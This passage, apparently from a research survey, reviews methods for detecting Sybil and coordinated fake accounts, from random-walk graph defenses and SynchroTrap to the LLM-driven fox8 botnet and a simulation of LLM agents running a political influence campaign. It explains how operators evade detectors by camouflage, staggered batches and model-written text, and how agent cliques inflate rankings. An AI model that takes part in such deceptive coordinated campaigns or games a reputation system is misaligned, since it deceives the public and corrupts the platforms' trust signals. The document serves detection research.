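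They used a standard lower bound. Let ε be the distance that remains between the walk's position and its long-run pattern, where 0 means that the walk has completely forgotten its starting point. Let μ be the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of step probabilities. The closer μ is to 1, the tighter the network's worst bottleneck. The mixing time T then satisfies

T(ε) ≥ μ / (2(1 − μ)) · ln(1 / 2ε)

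For the DBLP network of co-authors, μ is 0.997494. With ε = 0.1, the bound is about 199 × 1.61, or 320 steps. The proofs behind SybilGuard and SybilLimit require a much smaller ε, around 1/n, which makes the bound even higher.

Mixing time is measured from the worst starting point, and walks from most accounts mix faster. This partly explains why SybilLimit had worked in its designers' experiments. But Mohaisen and colleagues found that in most of the networks, a typical account still needed longer walks than those experiments had used. SybilLimit's designers had also removed accounts with few friends. When Mohaisen and colleagues did the same to DBLP, the network mixed faster but shrank from 614,981 authors to 145,497, so a service that adopted this fix would turn away about three quarters of its users.

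Longer walks don't solve the problem either, because they are more likely to stray into the Sybil region. With n honest accounts and walks of w steps, SybilLimit's guarantee holds only if there are fewer than n / w attack edges. For a million honest accounts, the limit is 100,000 attack edges at ten steps, but only 500 at 2,000 steps. But if the walks stay short, the system rejects honest people in remote parts of the network.

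The two claims behind the graph methods also tend not to hold for the same network. Networks whose links require real acquaintance, such as co-author networks, generally mixed more slowly than Facebook, where people add near-strangers. The links that an operator would find hardest to win therefore tend to form the networks that random walks take longest to cover. LiveJournal is an exception, because its ties are loose and online but it mixed the most slowly of all.

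### The Sybil identities on Renren

Researchers had mostly tested the graph methods by adding simulated attackers to real networks. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) studied real attackers on Renren, then China's largest social network, with 120 million users. Renren gave them data on 667,723 accounts it had banned as Sybils, including about 100,000 that their detector had caught.

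Only 20 per cent of these accounts were friends with another Sybil. The other 80 per cent had befriended only ordinary users, so there was no Sybil region for a random walk to avoid. Most of the linked accounts belonged to one cluster of 63,541, but that cluster had 134,941 friendships inside it and 9,848,881 with ordinary users, or about 73 outside for every one inside. All 7,094 clusters had more friendships outside than inside.

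The large cluster also seems to have formed by accident. Operators who wanted to link their accounts would have done so before approaching strangers, but in a sample of 1,000 accounts from the cluster, the links to other Sybils appeared at random points in nearly every account's history. Yang and colleagues attributed this to commercial tools, one of which cost $37, that find popular users to befriend. Successful Sybils are popular too, so the tools sometimes selected them, and Sybils accept almost every friend request. So two linked Sybils on Renren could easily belong to different operators.

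In a hand-checked sample of 1,000 Sybils and 1,000 ordinary users, recipients accepted 26 per cent of friend requests from Sybils and 79 per cent of those from ordinary users. But an operator can make up for refusals by sending more requests. At a 26 per cent acceptance rate, an account needs about 385 requests to gain 100 friends. About 70 per cent of the Sybils sent at least 40 requests an hour, fast enough to send 385 in less than ten hours.

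The data cover only Sybils that Renren caught, which may bias the result. The researchers' detector looks for accounts whose friends don't know one another, so it would tend to miss a tightly linked group. However, Renren caught most of the accounts with earlier methods that did not use this detector.

### Strangers who accept

In *The Socialbot Network* (2011), Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues ran the attack on Facebook themselves, to test how easily "socialbots", programs that control an account and pass as a person, could make friends. According to Route Fifty's *'Socialbot' fools Facebook, and users give up their info* (2011), the researchers ran 49 male and 53 female accounts from one machine and first made them friends with one another. In the first two weeks the bots sent requests to 5,053 random users, and 976 of them (19 per cent) accepted. The acceptance rate was 22.3 per cent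 for female accounts and 15.9 per cent for male ones.

The bots then sent friend requests to the friends of their new friends. Graham Cluley's *Socialbot Network finds it easy to harvest data from Facebook users* reports that 60 per cent of these people accepted. Facebook blocked only 20 of the 102 accounts during the eight-week experiment.

Even if SybilLimit's guarantee had held here, it would have been useless, because it allows about ten Sybil identities per attack edge. There were only 102 fakes to keep out, and the first 976 friendships would have allowed nearly 10,000.

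Fake accounts could link to honest ones even more easily on Twitter, because some honest users follow back anyone who follows them. Ghosh and colleagues showed in 2012 that this practice, known as link farming, was widespread. *SybilFuse* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) measured how concentrated the resulting links were in a network of 21 million Twitter accounts. It counted only mutual follows as links and treated the 145,156 accounts that Twitter had suspended as Sybils. Each Sybil had about 127 links to honest accounts on average, but 90 per cent of these links led to 3 per cent of the honest accounts, which Gao and colleagues took to be celebrities who return follows. An operator can therefore get many links by finding the users who accept everybody, without having to deceive the average user.

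Alvisi and colleagues worked out how high the acceptance rate must be before the graph gives nothing away. Their imaginary operator builds an exact copy of the honest network and sends as many friend requests to honest users as they have friendships among themselves. The test is *conductance*, which for a set S of accounts is

φ(S) = friendships that leave S / sum of the degrees in S

The conductance of a whole network is the lowest conductance of any set of nodes that holds no more than half of the total degree, so a low value means the network has a bottleneck. For 63,392 Facebook accounts in New Orleans, the estimated conductance was 0.020 before the attack. If honest users accepted 1 per cent of the attackers' requests, it fell to 0.005, because the attack edges formed a clear bottleneck. If they accepted 10 per cent, it was 0.020, the same as before the attack.

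If users accept 10 per cent of requests, the operator needs about 13 requests for each fake account. Real users accepted 26 per cent on Renren and 19 per cent on Facebook. The calculation assumes that the operator sends most requests to popular users, as the tools on Renren did.

### White lists and hybrids

Alvisi and colleagues concluded that defenders should stop trying to classify every account. An honest user can instead rank other accounts by trust and accept only as many of the top ones as needed. The researchers recommended ranking with Personalized PageRank, a random walk that keeps jumping back to the user who started it, so accounts in that user's community rank highest. Random walks need conditions that are more likely to hold inside one community than across a whole network.

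A white list is enough for someone who wants 200 trustworthy machines to store a backup, but a platform that must decide about every account learns little from it about most of them. The white list also has to be combined with other defenses against Sybils like those on Renren, since a fake with a hundred honest friends and no fake ones looks like a popular person. Alvisi and colleagues therefore add simple checks on other properties of the graph to catch crude attacks first. They warn of a "Maginot syndrome", in which attackers bypass a defense as the German army went around France's border fortifications in 1940.

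Íntegro, which outperformed SybilRank on Tuenti, estimates each account's probability p of being a victim, a real user who befriends fakes, and gives the friendship between accounts u and v the weight

w(u, v) = min{1, β · (1 − max{p(u), p(v)})}

where β is a scaling constant. Trust then spreads as in SybilRank, but less of it flows along friendships with low weights. With β = 2, a friendship between two people with p = 0.2 keeps the full weight of 1, while every friendship of a person with p = 0.9 gets only 0.2. This reduces the trust that reaches fakes through that person, but also the trust that reaches the person's honest friends.

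The drawback is small if there are few victims. In a labelled Twitter network of 8,167 accounts, Gao and colleagues found that 75 per cent of honest users were victims. The 809 Sybils had almost 50 links each to honest accounts. Íntegro did only slightly better than random guessing on this network, even when the researchers gave it an exact list of the victims, because trust could hardly spread through the honest region.

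Gao and colleagues' own method, SybilFuse, first scores each account by how often others accept its requests, how often it accepts theirs, and whether its friends know one another. It then spreads these scores through the graph and can give less weight to links that look untrustworthy. In the labelled network, over 98 per cent of the 400 accounts it ranked as most suspicious were Sybils. In the network of 21 million, a random Sybil ranked as more suspicious than a random honest account 85 per cent of the time under SybilFuse, 57 per cent under SybilRank and 48 per cent, slightly worse than chance, under Íntegro.

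These tests give little evidence on whether weighting links helps, because the Twitter data had no useful information about individual links and every link got the same weight. SybilFuse's advantage over SybilRank came from the behaviour scores and the way it spread them. The labels in the large network are also imprecise, because Twitter suspends people with one account as well as operators with thousands. Twitter had suspended 71 of the 100 most suspicious accounts, and the researchers judged 24 of the other 29 to be fakes that Twitter had missed.

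### A fleet has the shape of a Sybil region

Suppose a company deploys 100 agents that all exchange work with one another, and only five links lead to outside accounts. The fleet has 4,950 internal links, so its conductance is 5 / 9,905, or about 0.0005. SybilRank would score it like the second group in the eight-account example, far below everyone else.

By the same formula, the large Renren cluster had a conductance of 0.97. A method that looks for groups with few outside links would flag the company's agents and pass all 63,541 Sybils. The Renren operators needed to befriend strangers to get an audience for their advertising, but a company whose agents work for it has no such need.

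The company could have its agents make more outside friends, but then they might fail the behavioural tests. A new agent that contacts many strangers, accepts every request and has contacts who don't know one another matches Renren's Sybils on every SybilFuse measure except, perhaps, how often others accept its requests.

A deeper problem is that links between agents don't reflect a decision to trust, as edges between people did in SybilGuard. An agent that offers a public service may answer any caller, so a record of the call shows only that it took place. On Facebook, people refused four out of five requests from socialbots, but a Sybil agent may be able to link to an honest agent that offers a public service just by paying for a call.

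Viswanath and colleagues had already asked in 2010 whether Sybils are necessarily bad, since people may keep separate accounts for work and family. They suggested letting people have extra identities as long as these bring no extra privileges. *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*, by Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues, later called this approach Sybil tolerance, as opposed to Sybil detection. SumUp, for example, counts roughly one vote per link into a trusted core from accounts outside it, so the fleet of 100 would get about five votes, and nobody would have to decide whether the company is deceiving anyone. But the limit still depends on links being hard to get, and the socialbots' 976 friendships could have carried far more votes than there were bots.

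### Ranking agents by competence

Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, replace friendship with a record of work. Their ranking, AgentRank-UC, is meant for a marketplace where agents hire other agents. At regular intervals, each caller reports how many calls it made to each agent, how many succeeded, and the quality, delay, cost and risk. The marketplace turns the reports into two tables. P holds the share of each caller's calls that went to each agent, and Q holds similar shares with more weight for good results. The ranking then solves

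x = α · Pᵀx + (1 − α) · v
y = β · Qᵀy + (1 − β) · w
r ∝ xᵖ · y¹⁻ᵖ

Here x is the usage score. As in Google's PageRank, an agent scores highly if high-scoring agents call it, and v gives every agent a small starting share. The competence score y works the same way with Q and w. The constants α and β set how much weight the reports get relative to the starting shares, and p sets the balance between usage and competence in the final rank r. Because r multiplies the two scores, an agent can't rank highly on usage alone.

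A clique of colluding agents can inflate its usage by having its members call one another. Krishanamachari and Rajesh prove that this alone can never give the clique the entire rank, provided the collusion leaves the competence scores unchanged. The guarantee is weak, because under their formula a clique of ten among 100 agents can still get up to 89 per cent of the rank if it has a tenth of the total competence score, starting shares are equal, α = 0.85 and p = 0.5.

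The proviso is doubtful too. The weights in Q grow with the number of calls, so calls within the clique can also raise its members' competence scores, and the members themselves report on those calls. Krishanamachari and Rajesh recognise that callers may report false successes, and propose signed reports and random audits of 1 to 5 per cent of the pairs of agents that deal with each other.

They tested the ranking in a simulated marketplace with a clique of five to ten agents. After 36 rounds, the clique's share of the total rank, across three types of task, was:

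| Ranking method | Clique's share |
|---|---|
| Usage only | 14 to 17 per cent |
| AgentRank-UC | 11 to 12 per cent |
| Competence only | 8 to 9 per cent |
| Plain success rate | 6 to 7 per cent |

In this test, AgentRank-UC reduced the clique's share by about a quarter compared with usage alone, but competence alone reduced it further, so including usage in the formula only helped the attackers.

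Krishanamachari and Rajesh used a simulation because no large marketplace with such records existed. The simulation can show how the formula behaves when its assumptions hold, and how much counting usage weakens its protection. But they gave the clique's agents a success rate of about 50 per cent, slower responses and higher risk. Any ranking based on good work would rank these agents lower, whether or not they colluded.

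The simulation included neither a competent clique nor an honest fleet, so it gives no false positive rate for fleets and cannot show whether real colluders do poor work. Real colluders would have little reason to do poor work, because an operator can run 50 copies of one strong model under 50 names, and each copy can earn a high score by doing its job well. AgentRank-UC would rank these copies like 50 good agents that a company runs openly, and a customer who asked all 50 for a second opinion would get the same opinion from each.

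## 2012 to 2021: catching accounts that act alike

From about 2012, researchers began to look for fake accounts by their behavior instead of their position in the friendship graph, and to judge accounts in groups. Even fakes that have made real friends tend to act alike when their operator uses them for the same customer. For example, 500 accounts liking the same five bakeries' pages within a few hours would be hard to explain by chance, though a defender could learn nothing from one of those likes alone. A *coordination signal* is a measured similarity in timing, content, targets or infrastructure that a defender takes as a sign of common control.

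*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) suggests that accounts run by the same operator act alike for economic reasons. Machines cost money and hijacked ones go offline, so an operator runs many accounts from a few internet addresses during limited hours. Customers also buy results by a deadline, such as a set number of likes within a set number of days.

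### Clickstreams on Renren

Yang and colleagues had found that most Sybils on Renren had no Sybil friends, but the Sybils did use the site differently from ordinary users. *You are How You Click* (Wang, Konolige and colleagues, 2013) compared the clickstreams of 9,994 banned Sybils and 5,998 ordinary users. A clickstream is the ordered record of every request an account sends to the website. *Clickstream User Behavior Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the paper, reports that friend requests made up 41 per cent of the Sybils' clicks and well under 1 per cent of the ordinary users', who spent 76 per cent of theirs looking at photos. Sharing and messaging, the main channels for spam, made up about the same share of clicks in both groups, so a simple cap on either would not have separated them.

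Renren's limits of 50 friend requests a day and 100 profile views an hour per account probably made the pattern clearer. Operators logged in to one account, used up its allowance and moved on to the next, and 70 per cent of Sybil sessions lasted less than 100 seconds.

The detector converts each clickstream to a string of symbols. Each click becomes one of eight categories, such as "friending" or "photo", and each pause becomes one of five ranges of length, from under a second to over 1,000 seconds. The detector then counts how often each run of up to five symbols occurs, and a standard algorithm divides all the accounts into about 100 clusters with similar counts.

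Staff label the clusters using a few hundred users they have verified as genuine. Any cluster that contains at least one of these users counts as normal, and every other cluster counts as Sybil. Wang and colleagues did not use known Sybils as labels because those would help detect only old attacks. With 500 verified users, the method wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary users and missed less than 4 per cent of Sybils.

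Renren then ran the system on a million random users, and it flagged 22,000. These included a large group that Renren's filters had missed because it put its advertising text inside pictures. Renren did not disclose how many of the 22,000 were really Sybils. If the error rate from the earlier test held, around 7,000 of them, nearly a third, were ordinary users. LinkedIn tried the system on 40,000 accounts, including 4,000 that its staff already suspected. The system flagged roughly 1,700 of those 4,000 and 200 other accounts. Many of the suspected accounts it did not flag had strange names or links in their profiles, which don't appear in click records.

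The rule for labelling clusters can mislabel honest software agents. An agent that opens 300 profiles in a minute resembles no verified human, so it falls into an unmarked cluster and counts as a Sybil. Staff could add an honest agent to the verified set, but that would also clear any Sybil agent that clicks the same way.

### Likes in lockstep

On Facebook, a page with many likes looks popular and reaches more people, so sellers offered likes in bulk. No one could tell from a single like whether the user meant it, so *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) defined only groups as suspicious. A group is in lockstep if at least n accounts all liked the same m pages and their likes for each page fall within a time window of fixed length. Each page has its own window, so the group may like one page in January and the next in July. A looser version also catches accounts that match the group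 on only most of the pages.

Finding every such group exactly is impractical at Facebook's size, so CopyCatch searches from thousands of random starting points. Each search starts from one like and collects the accounts that liked the same page at about the same time. It then looks for other pages that many of these accounts liked close together in time. In each round, it drops accounts that don't fit, adds accounts that do, and adjusts the pages and time windows to cover as many likes as possible. On a Facebook dataset of 3.3 billion likes, only about 13 per cent of the accounts caught in each run after the eleventh were new. This suggests the search had found most of the groups that met the definition, but it can't show how many attacks fell outside it.

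Beutel and colleagues call the effect on an operator "multi-user rate limiting". They illustrate it with limits of 20 accounts, five pages and one week, which are not Facebook's real settings. Suppose an operator has 1,000 accounts and 100 customers who each want 1,000 likes. The first four pages can get all 1,000, because four pages are too few to count as lockstep. From the fifth page on, the twentieth like within a week would complete the pattern, so the operator has to stop at 19. The total comes to

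4 × 1,000 + 96 × 19 = 5,824

likes at once, out of the 100,000 that the customers ordered. Waiting until summer doesn't reset the count, since the accounts still share the first four pages.

An operator who plans ahead can spread the likes more evenly. If 1,000 accounts are split into 25 teams of 40, and each team likes only its own four pages, every page gets 40 likes. But delivering 1,000 likes to each customer this way would take 25,000 accounts instead of 1,000. Finding the best possible plan is an extension of a problem that the mathematician Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951 and that had no general solution when CopyCatch appeared.

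In February 2013, investigators at Facebook examined 22 randomly chosen clusters that CopyCatch had found and concluded that all of them involved deceit. Only five consisted of fake accounts. Malicious browser extensions had produced 13, and the other four came from other malware, stolen passwords and social engineering (tricking people into helping). The accounts in those 17 clusters belonged to real people who had lost control of them or been tricked. CopyCatch had correctly detected that the likes had a common source, but a ban would have punished the victims. Facebook instead removed some of each account's recent likes and blocked it from liking pages for a month.

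### SynchroTrap on three accounts

A user can like a page only once, but can log in or upload photos many times. SynchroTrap, the system that Cao and colleagues built for Facebook, handles both kinds of action. It records each one as an account, a time and an object, which may be the target (a page, an app, a followed account) or the source (an internet address). Two actions by different accounts match if they have the same object and lie no further apart than a set time, for example an hour. With |A| and |B| for the number of actions by each account and |A ∩ B| for the number of matches, the similarity is

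Sim(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|)

This is the Jaccard similarity, which runs from 0 for no matches to 1 when every action has a match. Take three Instagram accounts that each follow four others on the same day:

| Account followed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 9:00 | 9:30 | 10:15 |
| Gym | 9:10 | 9:40 | 10:25 |
| Florist | 9:20 | 9:50 | 10:35 |
| Singer | 14:00 | – | – |
| Travel agent | – | 20:00 | 20:30 |

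A and B match on the first three targets, so their similarity is 3 / (4 + 4 − 3) = 0.6. B and C match on all four, which gives 4 / 4 = 1. A and C also share three targets, but always 75 minutes apart, so their similarity is 0.

SynchroTrap next links every pair of accounts whose similarity is above a threshold, and treats all accounts connected directly or indirectly by these links as one cluster. With a threshold of 0.5, B links to both A and C, so all three form one cluster even though A and C never matched. This helps catch an operator who works through a long list of accounts in batches, but an innocent account can also join a cluster by resembling a single member.

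Facebook took two precautions against this. It discarded clusters below a cutoff of 200 accounts, because staff had found that nearly every account in larger ones was malicious. It also cancelled an action only if every other account in the cluster had taken a matching action. In the example, it would cancel B's first three follows and nothing that A or C did.

Cao and colleagues report the results for August 2013. SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns and more than two million accounts in that month, and Facebook's security staff checked random samples by hand:

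| Type of action | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page likes | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Instagram follows | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| App installations | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Photo uploads | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logins | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

Facebook's existing detectors for likes, follows and logins had missed about 87 per cent of the accounts that SynchroTrap caught in those areas. Cao, who had also led the work on SybilRank, compared the two methods. Four fifths of the accounts caught installing rogue apps were in the bottom quarter of SybilRank's list, but some accounts that SynchroTrap caught were near the top. Hijacked accounts keep their owners' friends, so they score well in a ranking based on friendships.

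SynchroTrap's precision figures count malicious accounts, including hijacked ones. Of the accounts that staff reviewed for app installations, 29 per cent were fake, while attackers had hijacked 43 per cent with malware and 21 per cent through social engineering. Precision there would be much lower if only the fakes, which are Sybils in the strict sense, counted as correct detections.

### Networks of shared traces

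In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) turned these ideas into a general method that outside researchers could use on public data. The investigator guesses what the operator's accounts will have in common and picks a matching *trace*, such as a picture, a link or a posting time. The investigator then builds a network that connects each account to the traces it has left. Popular traces usually get less weight, because two people who mention the same celebrity have little in common.

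The investigator then drops the traces and links the accounts directly, weighting each link by the similarity of the two accounts' traces. After removing the weak links, the investigator treats each set of accounts that remains connected as a suspected group. The survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) notes that this network, unlike a friendship graph, can link accounts that have never had any contact. That makes it suitable for Sybils like those on Renren. SynchroTrap follows the same method, using an object and a time as the trace.

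Pacheco and colleagues tried it on five sets of Twitter data:

| Trace | Links kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Handles (user names) that passed between accounts | All | 7,879 accounts |
| Pictures of the Hong Kong protests | Top 1% | 315 accounts in three groups, one for the protests and two against |
| Same hashtags in the same order on one day, before and after the 2018 US midterms | All | 1,809 accounts |
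| Retweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in Syria | Top 0.5% | Groups for and against the organisation |
| Posts in the same half-hours, from data on cryptocurrencies | Top 0.5% | Groups talking up coins, and unrelated spam |

The clearest evidence of deceit came from six accounts that passed seven handles among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and appeared to be raising money from both sides. For the midterms, the researchers compared hashtags instead of wording because they expected operators to paraphrase their messages with a language model such as GPT-2.

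### Spreading out and blending in

All these methods depend on the operator's accounts doing the same thing at about the same time, so an operator who knows this can change the schedule. With a one-hour matching window and Facebook's cutoff of 200, an operator could have a new batch of 199 accounts follow a customer every two hours. After a week, the customer would have 16,716 followers from 84 batches, and no cluster would have reached 200 accounts. The operator would have to use each account sparingly, since two batches that followed another target at about the same time could be merged into one cluster. Facebook kept its window and similarity thresholds secret, presumably in part so that operators would have to guess them, though Cao and colleagues mention only confidentiality agreements.

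Cao and colleagues prove that SynchroTrap limits such an operator even if the supply of accounts is unlimited. If the detection period contains w matching windows, the number of accounts that can act on one target or from one address without detection is less than

w! / (⌊w/2⌋! · ⌈w/2⌉!)

For a week of one-hour windows, w is 168 and the limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, so the proof gives no practical protection. The customer's deadline and the cost of the accounts constrain the operator instead.

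Fake accounts can also evade detection by hiding their shared actions among harmless ones. If A and B in the example each follow ten more accounts at random, they still have three matches, but their similarity falls from 0.6 to 3 / (14 + 14 − 3) = 0.12. CopyCatch is less vulnerable to this because it looks only at the pages a group has in common and ignores its members' other likes. *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*, by Hooi, Shin and colleagues, presents FRAUDAR, a later method designed to withstand such padding. In a Twitter graph with 1.47 billion follow links, FRAUDAR found a group of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had posted tweets showing that they used services that sell followers.

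Operators can also make each account behave like a person. *The Art of Social Bots* (Latah, 2019) cites a finding that bots on Twitter posted only about four times a day on average to avoid attention. Wang and colleagues estimated how much a perfect imitator could do undetected on Renren by studying the most unusual genuine users in each normal cluster. Nearly all of these users made at most ten clicks a day on any of the activities that Sybils abuse, such as sending friend requests. An operator who had been sending the permitted 50 requests a day from each account would therefore need at least five times as many accounts to send the same number.

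That cost is real but bearable where each text-message verification costs 10 cents. As the imitation improves, the defender can also learn less from any one account.

### Thresholds without ground truth

None of the four methods had a reliable list of who controlled which accounts. Staff at Renren and Facebook could at least inspect the accounts a detector flagged, but, as on Tuenti, this could not show how many accounts the detector had missed. Outside researchers had less evidence. Pacheco and colleagues chose their cutoffs by looking at the results, and some of these choices guarantee a finding. If an investigator keeps the strongest 0.5 per cent of links, a network with 100,000 links will always yield 500 of them, even if every account belongs to a different person and none of them know each other.

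Investigators have just as much choice over the time window. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes an analysis of the White Helmets campaign that linked accounts if they retweeted a message within ten seconds of its posting. Pacheco and colleagues used half an hour in their cryptocurrency analysis, as a compromise between missing real matches and finding false ones. When they checked the cryptocurrency groups by hand, precision was low because many of the accounts were promoting something else. Those accounts were still coordinated, so precision depends on whether the investigator is looking for coordination or for one particular scheme.

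Pacheco and colleagues proposed a more principled test for later work. Investigators would shuffle which account left which trace many times, measure how similar the accounts looked in each shuffled version, and keep only links stronger than chance could plausibly produce. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) takes up this approach and combines evidence from several indicators. Such a test would remove the arbitrary half per cent cutoff, but it can only show that accounts did not act independently. Members of a fan club don't act independently either, nor do a firm's agents working from the same instructions.

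### Fans, campaigners and newsrooms

In the data from the 2018 midterms, the largest group on the day that Pacheco and colleagues examined most closely had 404 accounts and belonged to a network of 1,175. All 404 had tweeted through an app called "Backfire Trump", which sent President Trump a message calling for stricter gun laws whenever someone died from gun violence. Pacheco and colleagues say the app posts paraphrased text on a user's behalf. If the users were who they appeared to be, they were separate people who had chosen to let the same program post for them.

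The account owners in this case were in a position much like that of people who use AI agents today. One developer wrote the software and the messages for all the accounts, but each account had its own owner, who could leave at any time. A detector that uses only hashtags and timing cannot distinguish such a group from 404 accounts that the developer had invented.

Share buttons on news sites cause a similar error, because everyone who presses one posts the same text. Lowering the weight of popular traces helps with large crowds but can make the error worse for small ones. A common formula gives a trace the weight ln(N / d), where N is the number of accounts and d the number that share the trace. Among 10,000 accounts, a song that 3,000 people post has a weight of 1.2, while an article that only the 30 journalists at a local paper post has a weight of 5.8. The journalists would look more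 suspicious than the fans, although they have an obvious and honest reason to post the same article.

Source addresses are no more reliable as evidence. Cao and colleagues counted daily logins at Facebook and found that most internet addresses had fewer than 100 users, but a few had more than 100,000. People who share one of these busy addresses will often log in within the same hour without having anything else in common.

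A bot detector cannot tell honest groups from deceptive ones. Pacheco and colleagues ran one on the accounts from three of their studies. Coordinated accounts were more likely than others to get a high bot score, but in two of the studies most of them had scores typical of humans. Some were probably people running deceptive accounts by hand, and others may have been genuine supporters of a cause. Genuine users can also look automated. When Wang and colleagues inspected the ordinary users their system wrongly flagged on Renren, they found people who sent friend requests or browsed profiles as aggressively as Sybils do.

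These errors mattered less when platforms rarely flagged honest groups of this kind. Facebook could set a cutoff of 200 accounts and find almost only malicious accounts above it, because in 2013 few honest operators had that many accounts doing the same thing at once. Anthropic's search through the DNA data used 949 agent sessions, and the cutoff does not protect a fleet of that size from being flagged.

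### Coordination and deceit

Platforms can reply that they don't punish people for acting together. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bans "coordinated inauthentic behavior". *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) quotes Meta's definition, which covers accounts or other assets "working in concert" to engage in inauthentic behaviour, where fake accounts are "central to the operation". Inauthentic behaviour includes misrepresenting who one is and artificially boosting content. The journalists and the fans don't break this rule, and neither does a company that labels its agents.

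The reply is sound as policy, but it requires evidence that none of the four methods produces. Di Marco and colleagues studied 11 million tweets from the 2019 British general election with a method that marks the accounts with the top 1 per cent of similarity scores as coordinated. They stress that they call these accounts only "coordinated", not "inauthentic", because the data do not show whether anyone behind them was pretending.

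To study campaigns by governments, researchers used a public dataset of accounts that a major platform had identified and removed. Each campaign comes with a control group of users who posted with the same hashtags at the same time but had no known part in it. Comparing suspects with these users is a much better test than comparing them with random users, because the controls care about the same topics. But the labels come from the platform's investigations, so the control group may include accounts from an operation that the platform missed.

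A platform knows more than outside researchers do. Facebook can trace a cluster found by SynchroTrap to the internet addresses, browser types and cookies behind it. If 300 accounts log in from one machine with the same cookies, they very probably share an operator, though the operator may be a thief using other people's accounts. To show deceit, the platform also has to compare what it knows about the operator with what the accounts tell other users. The six accounts that posed as both supporters and opponents of Trump contradicted one another. The Russian accounts on X claimed to belong to people living in Minneapolis, but a panel in Russia controlled them.

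This comparison is easy when accounts label themselves honestly or lie outright, but harder when they don't say who runs them. Suppose a software company runs 50 agents that answer questions on a public forum under ordinary first names. They never claim to be human or independent, but they often recommend the company's products, and readers may well take them for 50 satisfied customers. The company's login records would prove that it controls all 50. The forum would still have to decide in its rules whether using first names without disclosing the company's control counts as a false identity before any detector could enforce those rules.

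## 2023 to 2026: language models remove the traces that scripts left

Accounts that share an operator look alike for two reasons. First, a script can post one message from 500 accounts for almost nothing, but before language models, posting 500 different messages meant paying writers. Second, the accounts all work from the operator's one budget and serve the same set of customers.

| Signal | Why the accounts share it | What a language model changes |
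|---|---|---|
| Copied text | New wording took paid labour | Each account can have its own wording |
| Fixed intervals | Simple scripts run on a timer | An agent can post when something happens |
| Thin profiles | Biographies and conversations took labour | The model writes both |
| Infrastructure | Machines and hosting cost money | Nothing |
| Payment | One operator pays the bills | Nothing |
| Targets | A customer wants particular pages or people promoted | Nothing |
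| Common aim | The accounts exist for one purpose | The wording varies, but the aim stays |

An operator can still spread hosting and payments over several suppliers, but language models do little to reduce the cost of doing so. The last four rows also describe any company that openly runs its own agents.

### The fox8 botnet

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) described 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write their posts. They found the accounts because the operator's software mistakenly tweeted ChatGPT's replies even when it had refused an instruction, and those refusals often began with "as an AI language model".

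The phrase alone was a poor way to identify bots. It appeared in tweets from 9,112 accounts between October 2022 and April 2023, and in a sample of 100 accounts, 76 probably belonged to people quoting ChatGPT. But several of the bot-like accounts repeatedly linked to the same three websites, including fox8.news, so Yang and Menczer collected every account that linked to any of the three.

The websites were better evidence of a shared operator than the text. Someone had registered all three over two consecutive days in February 2023. They shared an IP address and apparently a design template, and they took all their articles from established outlets.

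The fox8 accounts passed as human when viewed individually. Most were over seven years old, and they mixed original posts, replies and retweets, with occasional selfies stolen from other sites. Botometer, a widely used bot detector that considers over 1,000 features of an account, missed nearly all of them. They were easier to spot as a group. Each had about 13 followers inside the botnet, with little variation, whereas in real communities a few people have many followers and most have few. A pair of fox8 accounts was also about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as a pair from a comparison group that had used the same phrase.

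Detectors of machine-written text did little better than Botometer. GPTZero rated even the posted refusals as human. OpenAI's own classifier recognised the refusals but gave the other tweets scores across the whole range. Averaging its scores for each account separated the bots fairly well from 1,140 human accounts. But when Yang and Menczer applied the cutoff from that test to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, it flagged 815, or 41 per cent. They checked the 250 with the highest scores by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the errors came from very short tweets, such as "thank you" and "amen", which scored high.

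A simple filter would have blocked the refusals, so this sample would not include a more careful operator. Today even a perfect detector of model-written text would reveal little about Sybil identities, because many honest people also write with a model's help.

### Detectors trained on older bots

Botometer had been trained on bots that predated ChatGPT. In 2025, Qiao and colleagues published BotSim, a simulated botnet. According to *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026), BotSim showed that other detectors trained on traditional datasets lose accuracy on accounts driven by a language model.

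One remedy is to train detectors on newer bots. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) presents a detector that outperformed 11 others on BotSim's data and on fox8-23, the dataset that Yang and Menczer built from their botnet. However, its training data came from other accounts in the same two datasets. All the bots in fox8-23 apparently served one operator and mostly promoted cryptocurrency, while the human tweets were written years before ChatGPT. A detector could therefore do well on fox8-23 by recognising the topic or the year.

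Simulated datasets can have a similar flaw. OASIS, another simulation, contains only bots, so *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) added 1,000 human accounts before testing detectors on it. When bots and humans come from different sources, a detector may learn to tell the sources apart.

### Ten agents with a common goal

The fox8 accounts seem to have followed a programmed routine, with ChatGPT supplying the words. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when agents choose their own actions, using a simulated social network of 50 language-model agents over 50 rounds. Ten agents had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other forty played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter accounts, and half of them sympathised with the campaign.

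The ten campaigners received different amounts of information in three versions of the experiment. In the first, they knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics, which a separate agent merged into a shared plan. None of the versions included instructions on how to coordinate.

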